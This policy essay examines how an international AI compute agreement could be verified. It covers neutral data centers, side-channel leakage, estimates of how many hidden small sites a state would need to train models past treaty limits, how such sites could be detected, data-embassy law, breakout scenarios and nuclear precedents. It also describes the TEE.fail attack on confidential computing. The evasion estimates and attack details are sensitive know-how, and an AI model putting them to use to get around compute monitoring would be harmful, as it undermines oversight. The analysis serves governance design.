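An optical isolator lets light through a fiber in only one direction, so a machine can receive data without being able to send a signal back through that fiber. Like the splitters in the Glass Perimeter, it contains no logic that anyone could reprogram. But it controls only the fiber, so a machine might still leak data by radio, sound or changes in its power use.

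Guards, shielding and sensors have to deal with those leaks, but MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* argues that they need not be perfect. At 5 kilobits a second, smuggling out a model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years, and periodically wiping the machines' memory would make this harder still. That is more reassuring for the Prover, whose main secret is very large, than for the Verifier. The same leak would carry 54 megabytes in a day, which is probably more than enough for the text of the Verifier's secret tests.

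The machines also have to produce the same results. If the American machine used Nvidia chips and the Chinese one used Huawei's, ordinary rounding differences could look like cheating, and the recent work on reproducing results exactly across AMD and Nvidia chips did not include Huawei's. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* mentions two ways around this. The Verifier could rerun the work on the same type of chip that the Prover used, and control everything that goes in and out of that chip so that it doesn't have to trust it. Or it could emulate the Prover's chip in software on its own machines, but existing software emulates only individual arithmetic units, and someone would have to extend it to a whole AI system.

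Under these designs, each government still trusts a processor, but one built by its own engineers. The designs depend much more heavily on guards, inspectors and the building itself. If they work, the neutral center and the sealed rooms in national data centers could both operate without confidential computing.

### Computing that nobody declared

These arrangements don't help if the forbidden work happens in a building the inspectors don't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into watching the known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They conclude that finding hidden chips becomes unworkable first as the computing needed for a violation shrinks.

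Suppose a state hides 16 H100s, the most that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored in one place. If each chip runs at half its nominal 10¹⁵ operations per second, together they perform 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of the largest in late 2025, would take them roughly 1,980 years. A thousand such sites would need about two years if they could work together with no loss of efficiency. Using 8-bit numbers, which roughly doubles an H100's speed, would roughly halve both times.

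Until recently, the losses would have been crippling, because chips in a normal training run exchange results after every step. In newer methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for a while, then sends the others a compressed summary of how its weights have changed. The sites average these summaries and continue training. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes the largest such run over ordinary internet connections, which trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens of text. Participants could join and leave freely, and the model was competitive with conventionally trained models of similar scale. The run used about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, or a thousandth of the compute used in the example.

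*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) calls the communication problem "effectively solved" for training in which every site holds a full copy of the model. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) is more cautious about training across institutions over the public internet, where it describes remaining systems obstacles to both pretraining and fine-tuning. Large companies can train across sites more easily because they can lay fast cables between their own data centers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that developers have already trained several frontier models across more than one data center.

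*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman 2026), a MIRI paper, gives the most detailed estimate of what a cheater could do. Rahman simulated about two years of training across hidden sites, each with at most the computing power of 16 H100s, connected at 100 megabits a second. The last column of the table shows how much computing a single data center would need to produce an equally good model.

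| Hidden training compute (FLOP) | Sites | Cost of hardware | Equivalent in one data center (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 2.1 × 10²⁵ (GPT-4) | 101 | $91 million | 7.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ (Llama 3.1-405B) | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

Two sites, each legal on its own, are enough to break the MIRI draft's limit on training, so a small violation is cheap. Larger violations are very inefficient because losses grow as sites are added. Each site in the two-site case contributes about 8 × 10²³ FLOP before losses. At that rate, about 120 sites would reach 10²⁶ FLOP, but in the simulation it takes 4,706. Using 4,706 sites instead of 101 costs about 40 times as much and yields less than three times the effective training compute.

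This is mainly because the copies of the model drift apart as their number grows, so averaging them wastes more of the work, and because each site has limited memory. The memory limit forces the cheater either to train a model that is too small for the amount of data or to split a larger one across sites and send far more traffic between them. The thousand sites in the example would therefore fall well short of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and in Rahman's model they would not reach 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

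These figures are rough, especially for the largest runs. Rahman fitted the most important parts of the model to experiments with at most 16 copies and 16 billion parameters, then extrapolated to up to 250 times more copies. Better methods could make hidden training more efficient. Rahman assumes the cheater has all the fresh training data it needs, which favors the cheater at the largest scales. But the claim that a few dozen small sites could exceed 10²⁵ FLOP does not depend on the most extreme extrapolations.

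Harack and colleagues designed their scheme on the pessimistic assumption that spreading a training run across sites would carry very little penalty. Rahman's results suggest this is about right for small runs and too pessimistic for the largest. Tiny hidden sites are therefore a much smaller threat to an agreement that caps training at 10²⁶ FLOP than to one that caps it at 10²⁴ FLOP.

### Reinforcement learning and inference

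Rahman looked at pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, because it needs the most communication. Rahman says that reinforcement learning and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) are easier to spread across sites. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks through a form of inference, which separate sites can run without constantly exchanging data. As developers devote more of their computing to these later stages, more of a model's capability could come from work that is easy to hide.

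The MIRI draft would ban fine-tuning above 10²³ FLOP. A single site with 16 H100s, at the speed assumed above, would reach that limit in about 145 days without any outside communication. A cheater could copy an inspector-approved model to an unmonitored site and improve it there. Inspectors at the original data center would have no reason to object to the copying.

Inference has the same problem. Rahman cites research suggesting that running a model over its working life takes about as much computing as training it, to within a factor of ten, and that extra computing during use can partly substitute for more training. A state could therefore use hidden chips to get more out of a permitted model, or to run it for a purpose the agreement forbids.

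Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a model's weights inside a highly secure data center and monitoring it closely. This is a good argument for shared facilities, where the weights of frontier models could stay in the building. This approach would not help with models whose weights are already public.

### How to find the hidden sites

Koopmanschap and Barten say that satellites reliably reveal data centers above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. The cooling equipment makes the large sites recognizable. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. At that rate, 16 would draw about 21 kilowatts, or 0.2% of the 10-megawatt threshold. Scher and colleagues compare the 700 watts that one H100 uses to the consumption of an average American home. Sixteen H100s would be easy to miss in a workshop or an apartment building.

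Internet traffic is no more revealing, because in Rahman's model a network can exceed 10²⁵ FLOP with less than 40 megabits a second at each site, which is below the average upload speed in both the United States and China. At 10 megabits a second, the same run would need about $2.8 billion of hardware instead of $31 million. But a government could impose that limit only by slowing down ordinary broadband, and a state that was cheating is unlikely to do that to its own sites.

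Sales records cover many more chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It located the buildings for only 15% of the total, but it used public sources and looked only for large sites. Governments could do better, since they can demand records from manufacturers and cloud companies. Plan A estimates that they could find 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% of 20.2 million would be about 300,000 chips, enough to fill nearly 19,000 sites of 16 chips each. A state holding just a quarter of them would have about as many chips as Rahman's largest network.

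New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and that TSMC dominates the packaging that joins this memory to the processor. If inspectors followed every new chip from the factory to a declared site, they would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips over searching for secret data centers.

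A large hidden network needs many people to install and repair it, and any of them might report it. Rahman cites Meta's experience of about one hardware failure for every 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a network of 4,706 sites with 16 chips each would have a failure about every 40 minutes, and some would require a technician to visit. The US Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward people who report illegal chip exports, and Rahman suggests a similar program for unauthorized training. Rahman rates the effectiveness of whistleblower programs as high against companies and other private groups but low against states.

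Suppose each hidden site has a 2% chance of being discovered in a year, independently of the others. The chance that no site is discovered over two years would be less than 2% for a network of 101 sites, 25% for 34 sites, and 92% for two. The assumption of independence is doubtful, since a state could put all its sites on military bases, but the calculation shows why low limits, which a few hidden sites could break, are so hard to enforce.

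Finding one site may not end the violation, because some newer training methods keep working when sites drop out. Rahman therefore recommends inspecting all the suspected sites at once. The United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear facilities at short notice, 18 times a year according to Rahman. A similar number of inspections could follow up good leads, but would be useless for searching thousands of ordinary buildings at random.

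MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that a combination of these methods makes it "highly unlikely" that a cheater could keep such a network secret. MIRI gives a similar answer to the objection that states would run covert projects, but only for large projects. Rahman's paper is more cautious, and rates none of the methods higher than medium against a state. The more cautious view seems right for a network of a few sites, but a network of thousands would be very difficult to hide.

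Some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed, which lets a cheater fit a larger model into a site that is still below the limit. Rahman proposes that states also register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. This rule would not require anyone to trust a chip. Under it, a cheater would need about five times as many sites to produce an equally good model, and the hardware for a 10²⁵ FLOP run would cost about 50% more.

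### What only a chip feature could do

Hidden sites are also where on-chip mechanisms have their clearest advantage. A data center can constrain only the chips inside it, and inspectors can't act on a chip until they find it. A chip that needed a new license every few months would stop working without one, wherever it was. If chips had to report their locations, it would be a warning if many stopped reporting at once. Rahman thinks location reporting would rule out hidden distributed training if manufacturers built it into a high enough share of chips.

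Current chips do not have these features, and Rahman says engineers cannot add them to chips that lack certain firmware. A cheater could also combine old and new chips in a single run. Licensing would therefore do little about the chips that exist when an agreement begins, which are the most likely to include hidden ones.

How far states can do without chip features depends on two things nobody has tested. One is whether a checking site built from untrusted chips can keep its secrets and still give the right verdict. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* says that a first demonstration of its gateway could consist of a single AI server, the gateway and a verification server. The decisive version would use both Nvidia and Huawei chips and give American and Chinese specialists months to try to steal planted secrets and pass off forged work as genuine. If they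 failed, the neutral center would no longer need confidential computing. Otherwise, both sides would have to find a chip they could trust or keep their most sensitive models out of the checks.

How much states would still rely on chips also depends on how small a hidden site can be before searchers miss it. A government could test this by having one team set up networks of 2, 30 and 100 small sites on its own territory while another looked for them using only power data, sales records, informants and inspections. If the searchers reliably found the 2-site network, states could enforce even a low cap without any new chip features. If they found only the 100-site network, buildings and inspectors might be enough for a cap near 10²⁶ FLOP, but a cap near 10²⁴ would need chips that stop working without a license.

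## Who controls the site, and what happens when a state leaves

An agreement that relies less on trusted chips relies more on whoever controls the building. A government asked to train its best models in a shared facility abroad would probably object that computing power is becoming a vital national capacity, and that the plan would make much of it subject to another country's laws and dependent on that country's guards and power supply. In a crisis, when the government most needed its chips, foreigners could decide whether they ran.

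The objection is weaker against the other arrangements. With inspected national data centers, each state keeps its chips on its own territory. If a host closed a small neutral center, a state would lose a way of proving its compliance but could still train models.

### Law, custody and control

Different states can hold different kinds of power over the same data center. Legal jurisdiction is the right to issue binding orders about the site, its data or the company that runs it. Physical custody is the ability to lock the doors, cut the power or carry the machines away. Operational control means running the machines from day to day, including holding the administrator passwords and choosing which jobs run. A government has all three powers over a military data center on its own territory.

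Commercial data centers are often operated by companies from outside the host country. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States. American companies ran only 18% of the projects, but these made up 48% of total investment, which the paper uses as a rough proxy for computing power. Among projects reported to have AI applications, the American share of investment was 56%. Projects run by Chinese companies made up 5% of all investment, though this is probably an underestimate because Chinese projects are poorly documented.

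The operator's nationality matters because a state can claim authority over its own companies abroad as well as over everything on its territory. The United States and China both have laws that require their companies to comply with government requests for data stored abroad. Richardson and colleagues start from an estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. Counting 48% of the other 46% as run by American companies gives the US government a possible legal claim over about 76% of the total. The figure is rough, since the researchers could not identify an operator for 36% of the investment and stopped collecting data in 2024.

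Richardson and colleagues stress that a government can have a legal claim without having control. Suppose a court in Virginia ordered an American company to switch off its machines in Norway. The company's staff would have to carry out the order, and the Norwegian police could keep them out of the site. Which government prevailed would depend on the company's cooperation, any agreement between the two governments, and which of them could enforce its orders at the site.

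A neutral data center needs a neutral operator and neutral equipment as well as a neutral host country. If the host hired an American cloud company to run the site, the US government could give that company orders, and the Chinese government could do the same with a Chinese company. The operator would have to be a treaty body that neither government could command, or a joint staff whose members could act only together. Neutral equipment would be harder to find. In the 775-project dataset, every AI project with public information about its chips used American designs.

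### Data embassies

A few states have set up "data embassies", which are data centers on foreign soil that remain under the state's own authority. Estonia pioneered the idea so that its essential government services could continue if its systems at home were disabled. It signed a treaty with Luxembourg in June 2017, and Luxembourg's parliament published it as the *Agreement between the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg and the Republic of Estonia* (Chambre des Députés, 2017).

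Luxembourg leases the rooms to Estonia, which owns the equipment. Luxembourg's officials, including its police and soldiers, may not enter without Estonia's approval, though the treaty presumes approval in a fire or similar emergency. No court may seize the machines, and the data count as Estonian state archives. Luxembourg must protect the premises as well as it protects its own. If negotiation fails to settle a dispute, three arbitrators decide it. If the parties fail to appoint the arbitrators, either country can ask the president of the International Court of Justice to do so.

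Despite the nickname, the site is not legally an embassy, and the 1961 Vienna Convention that protects embassies does not apply to it. According to Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data*, Estonia wanted a separate treaty because it did not want to be the first to test in court whether the Convention covers servers. The treaty gives people no immunity, according to an explanatory note published with it. An AI agreement would have to grant it, because inspectors and technicians from both rivals would work in the building and the host could otherwise arrest them.

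Saudi Arabia has proposed a general law for such sites, the Global AI Hub Law. Its communications regulator, CST (2025), asked for comments on a draft in April and May 2025. Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with 'AI hub' law* describes three kinds of "hub", which differ in whose law applies and who operates them. CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025) sets out who would run each. Saudi Arabia has not enacted the draft, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*.

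| Arrangement | Whose law governs the data | Who runs the machines | Who has ultimate physical power over the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian data center in Luxembourg | The treaty makes the data Estonian archives | Estonia | Luxembourg |
| Saudi private hub | The guest country's | The guest country | Saudi Arabia |
| Saudi extended hub | The guest country's | An approved operator | Saudi Arabia |
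| Saudi virtual hub | The customer's home country's | A company incorporated in Saudi Arabia | Saudi Arabia |
| Neutral data center | For the treaty to decide | A neutral institution, with the Prover and Verifier in joint control | The host state |

The host appears in the last column of every row. Even if its government gives up the right to enter a building, its army will still be the closest. The Saudi draft also gives the kingdom broad legal grounds for acting. O'Connell (2025) explains in *KSA* that officials could enter a private hub during a fire or national emergency. The Council of Ministers could end any arrangement on national security grounds or if diplomatic relations broke down. However, Saudi Arabia would promise in bilateral agreements to protect the hubs' connections and resources, which a remote site needs as much as guards.

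Harack and colleagues accept that a host can always take a site by force, and argue that every verification scheme must allow for this. Even a full embassy has only limited protection. Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, and Iran's government endorsed it. The International Court of Justice ruled against Iran in May 1980, but the last hostages did not go home until January 1981, 444 days after their capture. A similar delay in recovering a seized data center could decide an AI race.

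A host can also do a good deal of harm without entering the site by force, by refusing visas to technicians, holding up spare parts at customs or monitoring the signals that leave the building. The Estonian treaty protects the confidentiality of the site's communications but has no rules on visas or customs, which matter little between two members of the European Union. Rival states would have to add such rules. Estonia and Luxembourg are also NATO allies, so neither seriously expects the other to break the rules.

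### What a state would lose by leaving

Breakout is when a state leaves or breaks an agreement and uses the computing power it still holds to race ahead. Suppose a state has 100,000 chips, each performing 5 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP a second, and wants to do a forbidden training run of 10²⁷ FLOP. With all its chips, the run would take about 231 days. If half the chips are in a shared facility and the state loses them when it leaves, the run would take about 463 days, giving the other side nearly eight more months to respond.

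The delay depends heavily on the details of the exit.

| What happens when the state leaves | Chips it can use | Days to finish the run |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps all its chips | 100,000 | 231 |
| It loses half of them | 50,000 | 463 |
| It loses half but adds 5,000 new chips a month | 50,000 and rising | 306 |
| It gets the lost half back after 120 days | 50,000, then 100,000 | 291 |
| It loses half but keeps a copy of a half-finished run | 50,000 | 231 more |
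| The site is on its own soil, and it also seizes 50,000 of its rival's chips | 150,000 | 154 |

A state with its own chip factories can soon replace some of the chips it forfeits by leaving. A copy of a half-finished training run would help it even more, so an agreement that relies on forfeited chips must also keep the weights in the building. If the facility is on one rival's territory, that rival gains by breaking the agreement, because it would finish the run in 154 days, while the other side, left with 50,000 chips, would need 463.

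The Saudi draft law would keep its protections in force for at least 120 days after termination so that guests could move their data and services elsewhere. The treaty between Estonia and Luxembourg requires 24 months' notice. After termination, Luxembourg may hand the equipment only to Estonia's representative. If it cannot identify a legal representative of the Estonian state, it must guard the equipment until it can. This clause would be useful if a foreign power had occupied Estonia.

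These terms protect the owner's property, whereas a pledge against breakout works only if the owner loses something. A treaty could partly do both by delaying the return of the chips. In the example, a state that had to wait 463 days or more for its chips would get no help from them in its forbidden run, but it would still get them back. But it would have to trust the host to return them, and by then they might be worth much less.

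### A commitment or a hostage

The risk of losing its chips makes a state's promise more believable to its rival, but the state might see the chips as a hostage. In the example, the state would lose the same 232 days whether it broke the agreement or its rival had it wrongly expelled. A rival that could get the facility closed could threaten to do so in a dispute over trade or Taiwan.

The loss would have to follow a real violation and nothing else to work only as a commitment, so someone would have to decide what counted as a violation. If the rival decided, it could claim a violation falsely to harm the other state, and if both sides had to agree, the violator could veto its own punishment. A neutral panel might do better, but neither the United States nor China readily lets outsiders judge its security policy.

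Making both sides equally vulnerable could help. Harack and colleagues compare this with nuclear deterrence, in which each side accepts that the other could destroy it. They discuss the idea mainly for chip licenses, which raise the same problem. A state whose rival issued its licenses could struggle to restart its chips after leaving, while a state that issued its own could leave without losing anything. Cryptography can also divide the power to issue licenses among several parties, so that none can use it alone.

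Equal vulnerability is hard to achieve when one side has many more chips than the other. Suppose the United States had 500,000 of these chips and China 100,000, roughly the present ratio, and each put 50,000 in the facility. Losing those chips would lengthen a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP from 46 days to 51 for the United States, and from 231 days to 463 for China. If each put in half its chips and lost them, both runs would take twice as long, but the United States would still finish in 93 days.

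A shared facility could also suffer something like a bank run. If one side suspected that the agreement would collapse, it would want to remove its chips or weights first, and the other side would see this as evidence of an intended breakout. Slow, public withdrawal procedures would reduce the danger, but a right to wipe the machines instantly, which both sides would want as protection against theft, could increase it.

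Harack and colleagues also sketch a way to limit what each side puts at risk. The two sides would do their main AI development in large data centers at known locations, but could run finished models in sealed shipping containers. Both sides would inspect the hardware in a joint facility, and the owner could then move the container to a secret location. The container would keep sending evidence that nobody had tampered with it. If that evidence stopped arriving, the owner would have to bring the container back for inspection.

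A state that broke the agreement would then risk losing its ability to develop new models but keep most of the AI its armed forces were already using, so its rival would gain less by striking first. Harack and colleagues call the containers highly speculative. The plan also depends on the assumption that running existing models cannot shift the balance of power much, which becomes harder to believe as developers find ways to make models more capable by using more computing power when they run.

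### What states have done with nuclear technology

Governments have faced many of these problems with uranium. The Acheson-Lilienthal report, which the US State Department published in March 1946, proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run all plants that could make bomb material. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer and the others who wrote the report doubted that inspectors could police national plants. If the authority alone could run such plants, any national plant would itself be a violation.

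The plan also addressed the risk that a state might seize the plants on its soil. It proposed spreading the plants among countries, so that the others would still have their own and would not fall behind. In the chip example, each rival would host 50,000 of the other's chips. A state that seized the chips it hosted would gain 50,000 but lose the 50,000 hosted by its rival, so it would still finish its run in 231 days. The exchange would keep either side from gaining by a seizure, but it would not deter a breakout unless the owners could disable the chips they had lost.

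Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the United Nations in June 1946. He added a rule that no state could veto punishment for violations. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. Days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning and destroying the weapons first. In December the UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan stalled in the Security Council, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

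Soviet diplomats complained that the authority would interfere in their economy and that the United States and its friends would control it. The second fear seems reasonable given the ten votes. But Stalin had already ordered a crash program to build a bomb, so better terms might not have changed the Soviet answer. The case is discouraging for shared AI facilities because the leading state proposed to keep its lead until everyone else had opened up.

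Iran's experience with Eurodif, a uranium enrichment company based in France, shows that a state can hold a share in a foreign plant and still not receive its output when relations break down. In the 1970s the Shah's government lent $1 billion toward the plant and acquired an indirect stake of about 10%, with a right to a similar share of the output. After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new leaders canceled much of the nuclear program and stopped paying. They later asked for their money back and for enriched uranium. France eventually repaid the loan under a settlement reached in 1991, but Iran never received any enriched uranium from the plant. Iranian officials have cited the case ever since as a reason to enrich uranium at home.

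Each side could blame the other for breaking the bargain, but only France controlled the plant. Joint ownership has worked better among allies, as with Urenco, which Britain, Germany and the Netherlands set up in the early 1970s.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's fuel bank in Kazakhstan is the most encouraging example of a neutral host. The agency owns enough low-enriched uranium for about one full load of fuel in a typical large reactor, and can sell it to a member state whose normal supply has failed. Its board approved the bank in December 2010, Kazakhstan signed the host agreement in August 2015, and the first uranium arrived in October 2019. Russia and China, which border much of Kazakhstan, agreed to let the material pass through.

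An international body can therefore own material that a host country holds, even when great powers control the transport routes. But the bank took almost nine years to set up, even though it is a modest reserve of a product that countries can also buy on the market, and no great power's security depends on it. A shared training facility would hold chips and models that both great powers wanted badly, and chips would advance by several generations in nine years.

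The closest precedent for a jointly staffed site between rivals is the Joint Data Exchange Center. In June 2000, Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed to build it in Moscow, where American and Russian officers would sit together and share warnings of missile launches. They had reason to think it would work, because Russian officers had spent several weeks around New Year 2000 beside American ones at a temporary center in Colorado, in case the Y2K computer bug caused false alarms. The Moscow center never opened. The two governments argued over taxes and legal liability, and then their relations got worse.

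More recently, disagreement over where to put a shared enrichment plant became an obstacle in talks between the United States and Iran. In the spring of 2025, with Oman mediating, negotiators discussed a consortium in which Iran and its neighbors would enrich uranium together. The consortium would have given Iran fuel, but Iran also wanted custody and insisted on continuing to enrich on its own soil, which the American government wanted it to stop doing. The dispute was still unresolved when Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities on June 13 and the United States followed on June 22.

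### What Washington and Beijing say now

In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI. President Trump also opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He acknowledged, however, that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management.

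China's government speaks much more warmly about international rules. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as a possible headquarters. A year later Xi Jinping called for shared governance rules and technical standards, and in Shenzhen he urged the two countries to coordinate on AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. Beijing's support for shared standards is weak evidence that it would accept a shared facility, because the standards would not put any Chinese chips under foreign guard.

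At a White House summit in September 2026, the two governments nevertheless agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House announcement calls the talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese State Council's calls them an AI dialogue (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was not clear which incidents would be serious enough to report through the channel.

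Ahead of the next round of talks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that the United States and China expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). That exchange would be a small step toward a neutral center, which would need tests that both sides accepted. A week later, the public still did not know who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

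The main public result from Shenzhen concerned weapons. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting mentions no specific safety mechanism, though it does record Trump calling for cooperation on "super intelligence".

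Trump's position therefore leaves some room for a deal with China alone. A small checking center run by the two governments would not require a global regulator, and American officials might accept it more easily than a UN facility. But Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. A president who thinks this way will not want to put American chips where China could help decide how they are used.

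### Choosing a host

Several countries are already competing to host other governments' computers. Digital Watch's *Digital Embassies for Sovereign AI* (2026) summarizes a World Economic Forum session in January 2026 where a Swiss state secretary, Alexandre Fasel, advertised Switzerland's neutrality, stability and scientific expertise, and Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, stressed energy, water and fast approvals. At the same session, the Forum presented plans for a standard framework, which Fasel compared to a Vienna Convention. This framework could save rival states years of negotiating routine matters such as access and encryption.

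The Forum's Cathy Li suggested that countries might keep training and its data at home and do only inference abroad, as many have already decided to do. A shared training facility would require them to send training abroad. Governments seem most willing to move inference, which an AI agreement would least need them to move.

Neutrality also depends on who is judging. Switzerland adopted the European Union's sanctions on Russia in 2022, and Moscow stopped regarding it as neutral. Beijing might fear that Switzerland would likewise join sanctions on China in a war over Taiwan. China would also remember Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than a hundred governments while the CIA secretly owned it, for many years jointly with West German intelligence. Singapore, which Hausenloy and colleagues suggest as the home of their AI consortium, has close ties with both the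 United States and China but lets the US Navy use its bases.

Saudi Arabia has money, energy and a draft law, but its access to American chips reportedly depends on avoiding Chinese AI technology such as Huawei's chips. EnterpriseAM also cites Bloomberg's point that data embassies there could let the United States control computing power in the kingdom and keep it from China. One rival could thus use a site designed to protect a guest's sovereignty as a tool against the other.

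The 775-project study suggests some less obvious candidates. Richardson and colleagues found both American and Chinese operators in only five countries: Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia. American companies usually had the larger share of the investment, but in Namibia the shares were equal. China would probably reject Norway because it belongs to NATO. The other four at least show that both rivals' companies can work in the same country, although running separate commercial sites is much easier than sharing one.

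A small center could be built in many more places than a large one. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s need 130 megawatts. At that rate, a center with 1,900 chips would need about 2.5 megawatts, while one with a million would need 1,300, which few neutral countries could spare without new power stations. Construction is also risky. In the same study, 12% of projects had met delays, cancellations or other serious setbacks, and the rate was above average in some countries, including Malaysia.

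A host country strong enough to resist pressure from Washington or Beijing could also more easily defy them and keep the site. A weak host would struggle to seize the site and get away with it, but might give in if one of the rivals told it to lock the other out. Two or three small centers in countries with different allegiances would reduce both risks for checking, but dividing the chips used for training would bring back the problems of running one job across distant sites.

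Researchers can't determine which host the two governments would accept, but the governments could find out by each privately giving a mediator a list of acceptable countries. The mediator would reveal only the names on both lists. The governments could then open a small center in one of those countries with outdated models and a few hundred chips, under a treaty that settled taxes, liability and immunity before construction began. After a year, one side would stage a withdrawal without warning the other. The exercise would show whether the host's police stayed outside, whether the machines erased their data and whether the owners got their chips back on the agreed date.

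If no host appeared on both lists, a shared training facility would not be possible for now, and inspectors in national data centers would be a better investment. If the two sides agreed on a host but not on exit terms, they could still use a small checking center, because neither would lose much by leaving it. They would have reason to consider moving frontier training to a shared site only if both were willing to leave valuable chips there after the rehearsal.

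## Whether secrets and the site itself can be protected

Even if a host country keeps its police outside, a data center that two rivals inspect together will have people inside who work for one side and want to know what the other is doing. Before agreeing to such a site, each government has to decide what it could safely let the other side's people learn, and whether the building would survive a war.

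### What each side could lose

The model weights are usually the most valuable thing in the building, but they are too large to steal without a drive or a fast connection. A one-terabyte model is more than 300 million times the size of a page of text, which takes up about 3 kilobytes.

Training methods are easier to take off-site than model weights. A trick that halves the cost of training might fit on one page, and an engineer could remember it. In a report, RAND researchers consider such insights harder to protect than weights because they are spread so widely, and identify 44 ways of getting at them. But the researchers don't consider the problem intractable, and they think many frontier developers may already take the simpler precautions.

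Armed forces and intelligence agencies also worry that a rival might find out how they use their models. An agency's questions to a model could reveal which targets it is interested in. Even a sensor reading could reveal a secret location. Harack and colleagues point out that if a reading has a precise timestamp, an enemy could set off a loud sound or an electromagnetic pulse, see when the sensor registers it, and work out where the sensor is. They suggest never letting such readings leave the protected system.

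The Verifier's main worry is its secret tests, which are small enough to leak through even a slow connection. People can also leak secrets they remember. An inspector who has seen a clever method may unintentionally use it years later, and the Prover cannot find out afterwards what the inspector noticed. Nuclear inspectors have worked around this by measuring the outside of a shrouded object. Harack and colleagues suggest that human assessors who must see AI secrets see the most sensitive material early in their term and less sensitive material later, so that they can do useful work while their knowledge goes out of date.

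### Why a locked machine can still leak

Confidential computing works only while the hardware is intact. A processor can encrypt data before sending it to memory and store the key internally, but anyone who opens the case can still monitor the signals between the processor and the memory chips.

In October 2025, a team that included researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published an attack of this kind, called TEE.fail, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The researchers put a device between a memory module and its socket and recorded the traffic. The traffic was encrypted, but the same data written to the same place always produced the same encrypted pattern. The researchers could work out the processor's secret keys by watching for repeats while it used them. With those keys, they could forge the machine's signed statements, which also undermined the protection on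 Nvidia's AI chips. The attack required control of the operating system and access to the inside of the machine, both of which a data center's owner has.

Some data can leak without anyone opening the case. Harack and colleagues cite evidence that someone who measures a chip's power use a thousand times a second can extract data from it even when confidential computing is on. Averages over longer periods are much safer, so the power meters in a verification system should be designed to report only those.

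Seals, cameras and guards can keep people away from the hardware until something breaks and needs repair. At Meta's rate of about one hardware failure for every 50,000 chip-hours, a checking center with 1,900 chips would have a failure about every 26 hours, or more than 300 a year. A center with 57 chips would have about ten a year. In a small center, technicians from both sides could attend every repair or leave broken chips alone until a scheduled visit. A training facility with a million chips would have about 20 failures an hour, so a large crew would be handling the machines all day. Harack and colleagues list the cost of having inspectors present for all such work as a subject for further research.

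### How secure AI companies are in 2026

The usual standard is a scale of five security levels from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. The report distinguishes 38 ways of attacking a developer and estimates which kinds of attacker could use each, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-authored the report.

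| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Skilled individuals looking for an easy target |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal employees |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

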